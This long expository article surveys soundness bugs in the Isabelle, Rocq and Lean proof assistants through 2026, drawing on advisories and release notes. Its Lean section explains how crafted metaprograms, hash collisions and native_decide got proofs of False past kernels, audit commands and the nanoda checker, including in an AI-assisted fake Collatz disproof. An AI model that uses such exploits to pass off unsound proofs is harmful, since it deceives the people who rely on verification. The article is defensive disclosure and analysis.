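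If c = t is an assumption, as Wenzel and Paulson held, then Isabelle reasoned correctly from it. But readers who have to judge assumptions need to know which ones a theorem uses, and Kumar's proof of False showed none. To tell it apart from a sound proof, a reader had to inspect every definition in every imported file, including those unrelated to the theorem. Whatever implementers call the fault, it affected readers in the same way as an audit command that omits an axiom. Paulson's evidence that honest users had not been harmed does not cover an author who exploits the fault deliberately, like the one in Lammich's example.

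### Checking the proof of the repair

Kunčar and Popescu wrote their consistency proof on paper. Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach (2020) gave the first machine-checked version, using HOL4, in *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading*. They found two fixable mistakes in how the original proof handled variable names and substitution, the same area Harrison had blamed for nearly all the implementation bugs in HOL systems.

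Their work built on the formalisation behind Candle, the verified version of HOL Light, but they had to build the semantics almost from scratch. They also spelled out cases that the paper proof had left implicit or omitted. For example, the functions that translate between a new type and the old one must count as depending on the new type. Users may not overload equality or the choice operator, which picks an element with a given property, because the logic's axioms already fix what these constants mean. Overloading "for all" and "there exists" is dangerous for the same reason, since both occur in the axiom that an infinite type exists.

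To prove the theorem, Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach assume a universe of sets with an infinite member, which HOL4 cannot construct without extra axioms. They need such an assumption because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

Their result shows that definitions are safe if the dependencies terminate, but a proof assistant needs a program to check this, and a mistake in that program could let a cycle through. Kunčar's second discovery in 2014 was such a mistake. Gengelbach and Åman Pohjola addressed this in 2022 with a cyclicity checker that they had proved correct in HOL4. Kunčar and Popescu had meanwhile proved the conservativity that Wenzel had asked for in 2015, showing that one can eliminate every definition from a proof. These results make a repeat of the 2005 or 2015 contradiction much less likely, but they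 concern a mathematical description of Isabelle's logic, and Isabelle itself runs on a large body of unverified code.

### Failures that bypass the kernel

Paulson estimates that Isabelle has had about one error a decade. In the 2015 argument, Wenzel said that people came across artificially constructed problems about twice a year and problems in actual applications every two or three years. He did not say how many of these allowed a proof of False, so he and Paulson may be counting different things.

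A proof of False that came to light in 2025 bypassed the kernel. It used normalisation by evaluation, a method that turns an expression into a program, runs it and converts the answer back into an expression. Isabelle then accepts that the two expressions are equal without deriving the equation from the kernel's rules, much as Lean accepts the result of a compiled computation. Isabelle labels results from outside the kernel, but Wenzel conceded in 2015 that it tracked them "only half-thoroughly" and thought HOL4 did so better.

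Programs that users generate from their Isabelle definitions can also go wrong, even if every theorem about those definitions is correct. According to *Release Candidates for Isabelle2025-1* (2025), the developers had to update Poly/ML, the compiler on which Isabelle runs, that December because of a serious fault in the right shift operation on large integers. The fault could make a generated program return a wrong number. The developers fixed the compiler before the final release and added redundant checks of the operation.

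Another fault did reach users. Isabelle's *sorry* command marks a proof as unfinished and lets the user carry on as if it were complete. People usually check a whole development by running *isabelle build*, which should reject any file that contains the command. In Isabelle2025-1, released in December 2025, the build accepted such files under its default settings. Makarius Wenzel (2026), in *Isabelle2025-2 supersedes Isabelle2025-1*, traced this to a confusion of options that made the build treat commands as if someone had typed them interactively. He replaced the release in January 2026. For about a month, a successful build did not show that a development contained no unfinished proofs, although the kernel had not made a wrong inference.

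## Rocq: what its public list of critical bugs shows

Paulson's and Wenzel's figures for Isabelle are estimates, but the developers of Rocq, which was called Coq until March 2025, keep a written record of bugs that anyone can count. The file *critical-bugs.md* in the system's source code lists the critical bugs of stable releases since version 8.0. The copy that came with version 8.20.0, from late summer 2024, has 56 entries, 50 for bugs that the developers had fixed and six for bugs that they had not.

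Each entry lists the component at fault, the versions affected, the changes that introduced and fixed the bug, and the person who found it, with question marks where the developers don't know. Many entries point to an exploit, often a short file in the test suite. Another line records whether the bug also affected coqchk, a standalone program that rechecks compiled files.

The last line of an entry rates the risk, mostly that of triggering the bug by accident. A typical rating is "unlikely to be activated by chance". The developers put the risk of one gap in coqchk at "none" because exploiting it takes a specially crafted compiled file. That rating does not account for a dishonest user, who might make such a file.

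Rocq's list of critical bugs includes some that allow a proof of False, some that let a proof overwrite memory or run arbitrary code, and others that hide an unsafe step from the reader.

### Counting by component

The file splits some kinds of bug across several headings. The five guard-checker bugs, for example, are spread across three. The table instead groups all 56 entries by the part of the system that failed and counts each entry once.

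*Entries in critical-bugs.md, from the copy in Coq 8.20.0 (2024)*

| Part of the system | Fixed | Unfixed | Total | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of terms | 11 | 2 | 13 | Two constructors treated as one |
| Primitive numbers and arrays | 12 | 1 | 13 | Wrong products of large integers on 32-bit machines |
| Universes | 8 | 0 | 8 | Missing constraint between two levels |
| Modules | 6 | 0 | 6 | Constraint not saved in the compiled file |
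| Guard checker | 5 | 0 | 5 | Arguments left unexamined |
| Other typing rules | 3 | 1 | 4 | Missing substitution in a local definition |
| Audit with *Print Assumptions* | 1 | 2 | 3 | Unsafe setting not reported |
| Axioms in the library | 2 | 0 | 2 | Axiom about real numbers in conflict with the logic |
| Other | 2 | 0 | 2 | Compiled file not properly checked on loading |
| Total | 50 | 6 | 56 | |

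Bugs in evaluation and primitive numbers make up nearly half the list. To check a proof that 2 + 2 = 4, Rocq's kernel evaluates both sides and compares the results, and some proofs require it to run long programs in the same way. The kernel has three evaluators: one works step by step, one compiles the term to bytecode and runs it on a virtual machine, and one translates the term into OCaml and then into machine code. Primitive numbers save time by leaving arithmetic to the processor, so the kernel does not have to represent 5 as the successor of 4, 4 as the successor of 3 and so on.

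Nineteen entries in Rocq's list concern only the virtual machine or the native compiler, and similar faults in Lean would not count as kernel bugs. Only four entries concern the ordinary typing rules, the part that most resembles a textbook account of the logic.

An entry does not always list every affected component. In the forum thread *Old Critical Bug described as affecting virtual machine*, a user retested an old bug and found that it also appeared with the other evaluators. This was probably the faulty multiplication of large integers, judging by the version and the 32-bit setup. The entry for that bug now names all three evaluators but still lists coqchk as unaffected, on the grounds that coqchk has no virtual machine.

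### How long the bugs lasted

Eight entries give calendar dates for both the introduction and the repair.

| Fault | Introduced | Fixed | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axiom about real numbers in conflict with the logic | June 2002 | October 2004 | 2.4 |
| Two type parameters sharing a universe level | May 2006 | October 2011 | 5.4 |
| Wrong elimination rule for some inductive types | May 2006 | January 2014 | 7.7 |
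| Missing universe constraints on a type parameter | May 2006 | August 2019 | 13.2 |
| Further missing constraints of the same kind | May 2006 | November 2019 | 13.5 |
| Universe of propositions confused with a universe of data | May 2008 | September 2010 | 2.4 |
| Guard checker skipping some arguments of record projections | May 2014 | July 2016 | 2.2 |
| Guard checker unaware that some records could be recursive | September 2014 | March 2016 | 1.5 |

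The median lifetime is 3.9 years, but no bug in the table lasted about that long. The four longest-lived bugs all date from the change on 23 May 2006 that introduced template polymorphism. This feature lets a single definition, such as that of lists, work at many universe levels without the user writing the levels down. The developers fixed one consequence in 2011 and found a more general form of the same problem years later. The other four bugs lasted between 18 months and two and a half years.

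These figures slightly overstate how long the bugs went unnoticed, because they include the time taken to fix them. They also cover only the few bugs whose origin somebody traced to a dated change. Bug lifespans vary even more among the entries that give only version numbers. A guard-checker bug that the developers fixed in December 2008 probably dated from version 5.10, while a memory error in floating-point arithmetic arrived with 8.13.0 and was fixed in 8.13.1.

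### Falso and the virtual machine

Coq's virtual machine, added in version 8.1, could confuse two constructors of the same type if the type had more than 256 of them. Hardly anyone writes such a type by hand, which may be why the bug remained until 2015.

Under Coq's rules, a function on such a type can return True for one constructor and False for another. When the virtual machine failed to distinguish the constructors, it ran the same branch for both, and the kernel accepted the result. This made True equal to False, and a proof of False followed, as it did from Paulson's slip in LCF. Maxime Dénès and Pierre-Marie Pédrot found the collision, and Benjamin Grégoire repaired it in March 2015. A package named Falso let anyone import the resulting proof of False.

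The native compiler had a similar bug a year later. When it translated names into OCaml, it turned the Greek letter α and a certain string of plain characters into the same name. Two different definitions could become one, and True could again equal False. In both cases the typing rules were sound, and the error was in a translation that mapped different things to the same result.

A proof that depended on either bug would have failed in coqchk, which has neither fast evaluator and compares terms step by step.

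### The guard checker and the parameter that changed

A recursive function in Rocq may call itself only on a piece of its argument, as when a function on lists calls itself on the tail. Each call therefore gets a smaller argument, so the recursion must end. The guard checker enforces this rule by tracking which variables hold such pieces.

That becomes harder when a function f contains two helper functions, g and h, that call each other. Suppose g receives a piece of f's argument. If g and h always pass that piece to each other unchanged, it is still a piece of f's argument after any number of calls, and h may safely call f on it. Rocq's developers call a parameter uniform if it never changes across such calls. Recognising uniform parameters lets the guard checker accept definitions it would otherwise have to reject.

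From version 8.20, the guard checker decided whether a parameter was uniform by looking only at calls that a helper made to itself. If a function f had two helpers, g and h, that called each other but never themselves, the checker found no such calls and concluded that every parameter was uniform. But g could pass h a larger value than it had received, and h could call f on that value. The checker still treated the value as a piece of f's original argument and accepted a definition that never terminates.

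*Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint*, an advisory from the vulnerability-tracking company VulnCheck, reports that the bug lets users define a term equal to its own successor. No natural number has that property, so the term can be used to prove False. The advisory credits Tristan Stérin and Jonathan Brossard with finding the bug. Yann Leray fixed it in version 9.2.0, released on 30 March 2026 (Rocq, 2026), about a year and a half after the bug first appeared in a release.

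The bug is also listed as CVE-2026-72703 in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. OSV's *CVE-2026-72703* (2026) gives its publication date as 24 August, nearly five months after the repair, so anyone who counts Rocq's bugs by these dates will place this one too late.

Two more guard-checker bugs received CVE numbers that day. In CVE-2026-72705, a recursive function passes itself as an argument to a second function, which applies it to something that is not a piece of the original argument. When the second function is an ordinary definition, the guard checker unfolds it and detects the forbidden call. VulnCheck's *Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint Passed as a Higher Order Argument* explains that the checker did not do this when the second function was itself recursive. Version 9.2.0 fixed this bug too.

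Leray found the other bug, CVE-2026-72704, which was still present in 9.2.0. Rocq keeps a record of the places where an inductive type refers to itself, and the guard checker uses it to recognise pieces of a function's argument. According to VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Guard Checker Trusts Corrupted Recursive Tree After Transport*, rewriting an argument along an equality between types could make this record wrong, and the guard checker did not recheck it.

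The guard checker dates from the 1990s, and several people have extended it since. In September 2025, before any of these advisories, the changelog for Rocq 9.1.0 listed four guard-checker fixes for inconsistencies, nearly as many as the whole 2024 list. One of them removed a contradiction with the axiom that equivalent propositions are equal. The developers had already tightened the guard checker in 2014 because of another contradiction with that axiom.

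Authors can rely on such holes by accident. MetaRocq, a project that formalises Rocq's type theory in Rocq, had a proof that relied on a hole in the guard checker. Its *v1.4 9.0.1* release includes a repair to that proof.

### The universe check that stayed off

Rocq's kernel keeps a graph of universe levels with constraints such as "level u is below level v", and rejects a definition whose constraints cannot all hold. Without this check, a universe could in effect contain itself. Hurkens' paradox, which is related to Russell's paradox, would then give a proof of False.

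Users can turn off universe checking with the command *Unset Universe Checking*. If they do so locally inside a module, the setting should last only until the module ends. But Rocq stored the setting in two places, a global flag and a copy inside the universe graph. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Universe Checking State Desynchronised After Module Close* reports that closing the module restored the flag but left the copy switched off. If a user then queried the setting, Rocq would report that universe checking was on, even though the kernel still accepted definitions with impossible constraints.

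The advisory, which credits Gaëtan Gilbert and Brossard, is out of date in stating that no fix is available. Debian has listed version 9.3.0 as available since 26 September 2026, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (2026) shows that Fedora, a Linux distribution, closed its report on 6 October with packages of that version.

A fresh run of coqchk on the compiled file should catch a proof that exploits this bug, because the stale copy existed only in the memory of the session that produced the file. The advisory does not mention testing this. The checker seems less likely to catch a proof that exploits the bug in mutual recursion, because the faulty function is in the kernel's source code and coqchk has shared many kernel bugs before.

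### Why *Print Assumptions* can miss an unsafe step

*Print Assumptions* lists the axioms a theorem depends on, along with any definitions it depends on that the kernel accepted while a check was off. The command relies on the kernel having marked those definitions and does not recheck the proof, so it can miss a definition if the mark gets lost.

Rocq marks theorems proved with universe checking off as unsafe, but the mark can be lost through functors, which are modules that take another module as a parameter. Suppose a functor's parameter includes a theorem marked for inlining. When a user applies the functor to a concrete module, Rocq replaces each reference to the theorem with the body of the concrete proof. If that proof was made with universe checking off, the unsafe mark stays on the original definition and is not copied with the body. According to VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover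 Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking*, a module can prove False in this way and pass it on to a theorem that appears to have no assumptions. The gap has existed since version 8.6, and Jason Gross had reported it years earlier.

The command also fails to report that a user turned off universe checking while applying a functor. Before version 8.14, it missed unsafe settings inside a section (a block of definitions with shared variables) once the section had closed. Until version 9.2.0, it did not search the types of axioms, so it could omit an assumption that appeared only there.

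None of these repairs would help with the guard-checker bugs. A proof that exploits one of them uses no axiom and turns off no check, so *Print Assumptions* correctly reports no assumptions. The error is in the kernel, and only another program or a repaired kernel can reveal it.

The developers' remedy for the two functor gaps is coqchk, which rechecks the compiled file with the universe check on and rejects it. Across the whole list, coqchk is listed as unaffected in 28 entries and affected in 11, and its status is unclear in 17. One of the 11 is the general form of the template polymorphism bug, whose exploit coqchk accepted in both versions the developers tried, 8.4 and 8.9.

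Coqchk has also found a bug that the main system had missed. In 2014 Enrico Tassi ran it on the Mathematical Components library, a large collection of formal algebra, and discovered that Coq was not saving some universe constraints in its compiled files. According to the entry, a user could exploit the bug by mistake. Tassi's discovery is close to the kind of case that Paulson said he did not know of, although the same team wrote both Coq and coqchk.

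### The six unfixed entries

The risk ratings suggest some reasons for leaving bugs unfixed, though the list doesn't state any explicitly. It rates the risk from the two functor gaps in *Print Assumptions* as "moderate" for people who don't run coqchk and "none" for people who do. VulnCheck found the inlining gap still listed as unfixed in August 2026.

Two others concern the fast evaluators. One is a buffer overflow, in which an extremely large record or function causes the virtual machine to write beyond the memory set aside for it. The entry refers to a related problem in OCaml, the language Rocq is written in, so a full repair may also depend on OCaml's developers. The other can corrupt memory when an unsafe tactic evaluates a term with the wrong type. The developers expect this to cause at most a crash "outside a deliberate attack".

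The last two require a crafted compiled file or, in one case, a plugin (OCaml code that runs inside Rocq). One lets the kernel and coqchk accept false information about which names refer to the same object. The other, the coqchk gap with a risk of "none", is that coqchk doesn't check declarations of primitive types thoroughly enough.

### A larger kernel, more features or franker reporting

Rocq's list has 56 entries, while Paulson estimates one error a decade for Isabelle. Part of the difference comes from what Rocq's developers record. Their list includes three gaps in *Print Assumptions*, two faults that affect only coqchk, one bug that never reached a release, one that was probably harmless, and four problems with library axioms or the definitions they describe. A count limited to the kernel of released versions would leave out these 11 but still have 45 entries, some of which only a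 plugin or an unsafe tactic can trigger.

Rocq's developers also readily classify problems as bugs. The release note for Coq 8.7.2 opens with a critical universe bug in the virtual machine that had affected every release since 8.5. The announcement of Rocq 9.1 puts the guard-checker inconsistencies first (Rocq, 2025). Paulson and Wenzel declined to call Kunčar's circular definition a soundness bug, but Rocq's list would almost certainly have included it.

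The length of the list also depends on how much effort people put into looking for bugs. Gilbert, Dénès, Pédrot and Guillaume Melquiond, all Rocq developers, found 37 of the 56 bugs, alone or with others, and Gilbert had a part in 13. If they had spent their time on something else, the list would be far shorter, but Rocq would be no safer. An earlier copy of the list, shipped with Coq 8.16.1 under the title "Preliminary compilation", had 516 lines. The 2024 copy has 811, though its table of contents accounts for some of the growth. AI has since been used in the search too, and Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of False in a single experiment.

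But the bugs cluster around particular features, which frank reporting and hard searching don't explain. Ten entries date from version 8.1, which introduced the virtual machine and template polymorphism. Four more date from 8.13 and concern primitive arrays or floating-point numbers. Every new feature also makes the kernel larger, so the list cannot fully separate the effect of code size from that of features. Still, if code size mattered most, one would expect more than four entries in the ordinary typing rules.

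This supports Paulson's complaint that systems like Rocq put too much into the kernel, as does a prediction from Rocq's own community. Before the template polymorphism repair of August 2019, a contributor to the forum thread *What do you think of axioms?* wrote that critical bugs might still remain in advanced uses of the guard condition and unusual uses of functors, because people understood these old features less well. Six years later, version 9.1.0 fixed five inconsistencies, four in the guard checker and one in functors.

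## Lean: the kernel bugs and the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Carneiro (2024) recalls in *Lean4Lean* that Lean's designers wanted a smaller kernel partly because they kept hearing about contradictions in Rocq, whose kernel has many interacting features. They advertised Lean's simpler foundations and its external checkers as reasons why it would avoid similar contradictions.

### A clean record, then a bigger kernel

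Nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its release history. Carneiro also proved Lean 3's logic consistent, assuming standard set theory and, for every number n, the existence of n inaccessible cardinals (infinite sets so large that standard set theory cannot prove they exist). But Lean 3 never went through the AI-assisted searches that its successor did in 2026, so nobody knows how many bugs they would have found.

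Lean 4 is an almost complete rewrite, mostly in Lean itself. The kernel stayed in C++, but the developers extended it, mainly to make it faster.

Lean 4's developers added arithmetic on large numbers to the kernel. The kernel stores a million as a binary number, rather than as the successor function applied a million times to zero, and passes calculations to GMP, a library for very large integers. The developers also added direct support for nested inductive types, such as a tree that holds a list of trees, and added primitive projections, which read a field of a record by its position, as in "field 0 of x".

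According to Carneiro, some soundness bugs were introduced during the redesign that produced Lean 4. Lean also lost two safeguards: the old external checkers didn't work with Lean 4, and the consistency proof no longer applied directly because nested types and a new rule about records had changed the logic.

A soundness bug was found in the arithmetic in 2022. De Moura has credited an independent checker with catching it, so it may be the kind of case Paulson said he did not know of. A second kernel that does its own arithmetic is well suited to catching such a mistake, because its answer will differ from the wrong one.

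Lean users also have to trust GMP. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) warns that GMP versions before 6.3.0 contain bugs that can, in rare cases, make Lean produce unsound results. Lean's portable Linux releases had been using version 6.1.2. Since August 2026, Lean has required version 6.3.0 or newer.

One user used a metaprogram to give the kernel a malformed number that was neither greater than 2⁶³ − 1 nor at most 2⁶³ − 1, and derived Fermat's Last Theorem from the contradiction. A tool for rechecking compiled Lean files accepted the proof.

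### What Kumar published

The Collatz conjecture states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture in Lean, written with the help of AI. Paulson noted that the claim was not absurd on its face, since language models had recently become quite good at finding counterexamples to conjectures.

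The code also passed the usual automatic checks. It contained no *sorry*, the keyword that marks a gap in a proof. Lean's kernel and a recent version of the external checker nanoda both accepted it, and the audit command listed no axioms.

Everyone who reviewed the code could tell it was cheating, as could the AI system Claude, according to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, the post that announced the bet on whether an AI-generated proof will fool Lean's experts. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the code to a short proof of False and filed it as issue #14576. De Moura had a fix an hour later, Joachim Breitner reviewed it, and Lean 4.32.2 came out the same day.

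This quick discovery is weak evidence that errors in less conspicuous proofs would be found as quickly. People are suspicious of a disproof of a famous conjecture, and Kumar wanted them to look at his. A false lemma deep inside the verification of a company's software might have no careful readers.

On 2 August, Brossard (2026) posted an advisory about the bug, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, to a public software security mailing list. Brossard had used the bug to prove 0 = 1 with Lean's strictest checking turned on, and the official rechecking program also accepted the proof. The advisory quotes de Moura's reaction, "This is going to keep happening." Brossard asked for a CVE number and noted that Lean had neither a published security policy nor a private channel for reporting vulnerabilities.

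The advisory incorrectly stated that no stable release contained the fix, although version 4.32.2, which included it, had been out for five days.

### The argument that vanished

The mistake is easiest to see in a small invented example. Let Box be a type with two parameters, a type A and a number k. Its only constructor stores one element of A and does not use k, so Box A 3 and Box A 4 hold the same elements. A parameter that no constructor uses, like k, is called a phantom parameter.

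Now define a type Tree with two constructors. The first, *leaf*, stores nothing. The second, *node*, stores an element of Box Tree 3. Because Tree occurs inside Box, it is a nested type, and the kernel processes it as follows:

1. The kernel replaces Box Tree 3 with an auxiliary type, which we can call TreeBox. TreeBox has one constructor, which stores one Tree.
2. It checks Tree and TreeBox as two ordinary types that refer to each other.
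3. If both pass, it puts Box Tree 3 back in place of TreeBox and accepts the definition of Tree.

The number 3 does not appear in TreeBox, because Box's constructor does not mention k, so step 2 does not check it. If someone replaced the 3 with a truth value or a meaningless expression, step 2 would still succeed. Step 3 would then put the replacement back into a definition that the kernel treats as fully checked.

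Kumar's code put a bad projection in that position. Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, an entry in the Lean Kernel Arena, explains that the projection belonged to one record type but the code applied it to a value of an unrelated one. The code hid the mismatch with a hash collision, in which two different expressions have the same hash. A hash is a short number computed from an expression so that a program can compare expressions quickly. The kernel could then treat a value of one type as a value of another, which led to a proof of False.

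Brossard's advisory attributes the bug to the kernel's handling of projections. The test page instead describes the projection as "merely the payload" and the unchecked parameter as the real fault. Fixing only projections could have left the kernel open to another ill-typed expression in the same place. The actual fix makes the kernel check every argument given to a phantom parameter.

An ordinary user could not have triggered the bug by accident, because Lean's elaborator checks these arguments before they reach the kernel. Kumar's code used a metaprogram to bypass the elaborator. Lean reports an error when the same definition is written as normal source code. One of the two people behind the bet, a Lean metaprogrammer, finds this encouraging because investigators could automatically rewrite every definition in a suspicious proof as source code and see which ones fail.

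De Moura classifies the fault as an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's theory. The missing check fits that description, but a related case that Arthur Adjedj raised while reviewing the fix is harder to classify. In that case, a type E takes a parameter w, and its definition mentions E applied to something other than w inside a phantom argument. Lean's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"* states that nobody has derived False from the example, and that it is not settled whether a checker should accept it. As a precaution, Lean's kernel has rejected such definitions since version 4.33.1. Harrison described the same difficulty of telling a faulty logic from faulty code when discussing HOL.

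### Why nanoda accepted the same code

Chris Bailey wrote nanoda in Rust as an independent implementation of Lean's rules. It checked the phantom argument that Lean's kernel skipped. But the version that accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture did not check the name of the record type in a projection, so the bad projection passed.

Kumar's code therefore exploited two unrelated bugs with a single expression. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix had been available for a week when Gopinathan filed his report. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof.

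Both bugs came to light within about a week of each other, and de Moura's postmortem offers two possible explanations for the timing. Kumar believes it was accidental but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggests that models capable of finding this kind of bug had recently become available, so several people found such bugs at around the same time. No published evidence settles the question. If the model had seen the report, then publishing a fix for one checker made the bug easier to exploit against users who had not yet installed the fix.

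Brossard took the episode to show that rechecking with an independent program was not enough to protect against this flaw. De Moura still recommends it, provided people keep both programs up to date. Lean's public Comparator website now runs nanoda by default, and the developers track its new versions daily.

### Sorting the changes in Lean 4.33.0

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), published on 10 August, lists twelve kernel changes, two of which had already appeared in July's emergency releases. For most of the twelve, the notes state whether the change fixes a soundness bug and whether that bug affected Comparator users.

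The second question separates two kinds of bug. Some can be exploited through the exported proof alone, which is all that Comparator passes to its kernels. Others can be exploited only if hostile code runs in the same process as the kernel, where it can interfere with the kernel in other ways anyway.

*Kernel changes listed for Lean 4.33.0*

| Category | Change | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness bug that survives export | #14577 | Unchecked arguments to phantom parameters (the Collatz bug) |
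| | #14613 | Universe levels that may turn out to be the level of propositions |
| Soundness bug that does not affect Comparator | #14498 | Leftover variables in opaque definitions |
| | #14609 | A fault in the module system |
| | #14616 | Names that clash with the kernel's own auxiliary types |
| Possible soundness bug that does not affect Comparator | #14607 | Further checks for leftover variables |
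| Hardening, or no known effect on soundness | #14608 | Level parameters in definitions marked partial or unsafe |
| | #14615 | Simplifying universe levels in inductive types |
| | #14621 | Nested inductive types |
| | #14631 | Record names when comparing projections |
| | #14632 | Explicit checks of the kernel's internal assumptions |
| | #14633 | Earlier checks on the types of local variables |

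Six of these changes, #14607 to #14609, #14613, #14615 and #14616, came out of an AI-assisted search at OpenAI. In his postmortem, de Moura describes them together as fixes for "programming mistakes". The release notes list only three of them as soundness bugs and a fourth as a possible one.

The only new bug that survives export, #14613, concerns universe levels. Level 0 is Prop, the universe of propositions, and higher levels contain types of data. A level can also be an expression with variables, such as imax(a, b), which is 0 if b is 0 and otherwise the larger of a and b. A type at that level may be a proposition for some values of b and a type of data for others. The kernel has to apply stricter rules to anything that might be a proposition, but it failed to recognise some levels that could be 0.

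The bug behind #14498 shows why the developers worry less about hostile code in the same process. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of an AI model, and it became issue #14484. It involves opaque definitions, which the kernel checks once and never unfolds.

While the Lean kernel checks an expression, it creates temporary variables and caches their types. For ordinary definitions and theorems, it then checks that none of these variables remain in the finished expression. OSV's *CVE-2026-72711* (2026) explains that this last check was missing for opaque definitions. A metaprogram could leave behind the cached type of a variable that no longer existed, and the kernel would use that type. If the cached type was False, the kernel accepted a proof of False.

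The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced the fix on 22 July, three days before Kumar published his disproof. It noted that a metaprogram able to exploit this bug already had "other, blunter, ways" to get a bad proof accepted. Anyone who checked untrusted proofs with Comparator was safe from the bug.

The vulnerability entry appeared more than a month later, on 24 August. It lists 4.32.2 as the first fixed version, while Lean's notes list 4.32.1. It also lists Lean 3.3.0 and tags from 2017 as affected. The entry doesn't identify the change that introduced the bug, and its range starts at the beginning of the repository, so including these versions doesn't contradict Lean 3's clean record.

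### Three more routes to False in August

Lean 4.33.1 followed on 21 August and fixed three more bugs, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported. Two were in the kernel and involved tests whose results could change with the circumstances.

The kernel constantly has to decide whether two expressions are equal by computation. Its test never confirms a false equality, but it sometimes fails to confirm a true one. For example, it may confirm a = b and b = c but not a = c. This is normally harmless, because at worst the kernel rejects a correct proof.

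To save time, the kernel stored confirmed equalities by grouping the expressions. After it confirmed a = b and b = c, all three were in one group, so it would also confirm a = c. Whether the kernel confirmed an equality therefore depended on what it had compared earlier.

Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* shows how two different answers about the same constructor argument, each harmless on its own, led to a contradiction. When a user defines an inductive type, the kernel generates its induction rule, examining each constructor twice in the process. In the test, the kernel recognised an argument as an element of the new type the first time but not the second. The resulting rule's type therefore required an induction hypothesis that the rule's computation left out, and the next argument took its place. As a result, the kernel treated a type with two distinguishable elements, true and false, as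 a proposition. Lean counts any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so true equalled false.

The kernel consulted its groups only for expressions with the same hash, so the test needed expressions whose hashes collided during one examination but not the other. The fix replaced the groups with a simple record of the pairs compared.

The other kernel bug, #14807, concerned the rule against reading data out of a proof. Suppose a proposition has one proof that stores true and another that stores false. Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as equal, so if users could read the stored value, they could again show that true equals false.

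To enforce the rule, the kernel must check whether a type is a proposition. It did this by simplifying the type's own type as far as possible and testing whether the result was Prop. If the simplification got stuck partway, the kernel treated the type as ordinary data instead of rejecting it. Lean's *Test "proj-of-subst-prop"* uses a type that the kernel accepts as a proposition in one step. In another step, the simplification gets stuck, and the kernel allows the stored value to be read.

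An earlier example, Lean's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"*, reached the same contradiction using the faulty groups of equalities. The later one does not use them, so it would still have worked if the developers had fixed only the groups. Another variant, Lean's *Test "rec-of-subst-prop"*, recovers the data through the type's induction rule instead of reading a field. Requiring the simplification to reach a universe blocks all of these examples, but the developers had to make the correction twice because the code for inductive types contained its own copy of the old check.

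Nanoda and the official kernel both accepted the false proof that exploited #14807, without the separate bug that the Collatz proof had needed to get past nanoda. Three weeks earlier, de Moura had reported that nanoda caught every further kernel mistake found up to then. According to the release notes, lean4lean probably did not have #14807.

The third fault was in Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. The runtime counts the references to each object and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. The counter had only 32 bits, so on a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could create enough references to overflow it. The kernel would then keep using memory that the runtime had already freed, and the attacker could use this to prove False. Nanoda does not use Lean's runtime, so it was unaffected.

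According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), all three faults require deliberately constructed input. They matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources, but not to projects that only process their own code.

### What the bugs had in common

Between 22 July and 21 August 2026, Lean's developers released fixes for seven soundness bugs in the kernel, one in the runtime and one more possible bug. The bugs existed before that month. Version 4.28.0 of the official kernel accepts the test files for the Collatz bug and for both of August's kernel bugs.

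Some of these bugs involve features that Carneiro lists as additions to Lean 4. Nested types caused the Collatz bug and the name clash in #14616, and primitive projections provided a convenient way to exploit #14807. When Paulson complained that Lean's kernel contained too much, he had heard only a rumour that nested types were to blame for the false disproof, which the postmortem later confirmed.

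His explanation does not cover all the bugs. The cached type in #14484, the stored equalities in #14806 and the memory counter make the kernel faster or manage its memory, but they don't extend what users can express. A kernel for a much simpler logic might use them too. Paulson's own bug in LCF came from a shortcut of this kind. Moving nested types out of Lean's kernel would have prevented the Collatz bug but not the caching bugs.

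Carneiro doubts that more testing is the answer, because soundness bugs tend to occur where the developers never thought of the possible error and so never tested for it. The phantom parameter is a good example, since few people would think to test an argument that has no effect on the values a type can hold.

### The string that was empty and full

A more recent "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem looked just as alarming but involved no kernel bug. The security company Trail of Bits described it in September 2026 in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. The company's researchers were testing an AI code review tool when they found a bug in Lean's function for extracting substrings.

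The function has two versions, a definition in Lean's logic that the kernel uses and a fast version for compiled programs. For a one-byte piece at an extremely large position, the logical definition returns the empty string because there is nothing there, but the compiled version returned the whole original string.

The researchers used *native_decide*, the command that accepts a compiled program's answer as an axiom, to prove that the piece of text contained the words "a truly marvelous proof". They also used ordinary evaluation to prove that the same piece was empty. They derived Fermat's Last Theorem from this contradiction.

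For this proof, the audit command lists the three standard axioms and a fourth that records the use of *native_decide*. A reader who ran the command would know that the theorem depended on compiled code. The command listed no axioms for Kumar's disproof of the Collatz conjecture, because the error occurred within the kernel's own check.

The developers prepared a fix for the related memory error about 90 minutes after the report and merged it within about three hours. They took five days to make the two versions of the function agree. The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Version 4.34.0, released on 14 September, contains both fixes.

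### After August

The kernel section of the September release notes covers the three faults from August and additional defences. For example, the kernel now rechecks the induction rules it generates and does not compute numbers larger than 128 megabytes. In his October announcement of the new kernels, de Moura pointed to two postmortems, dated 1 and 24 August, and mentioned no later soundness bug. No later bug seems to have attracted public attention by early December 2026.

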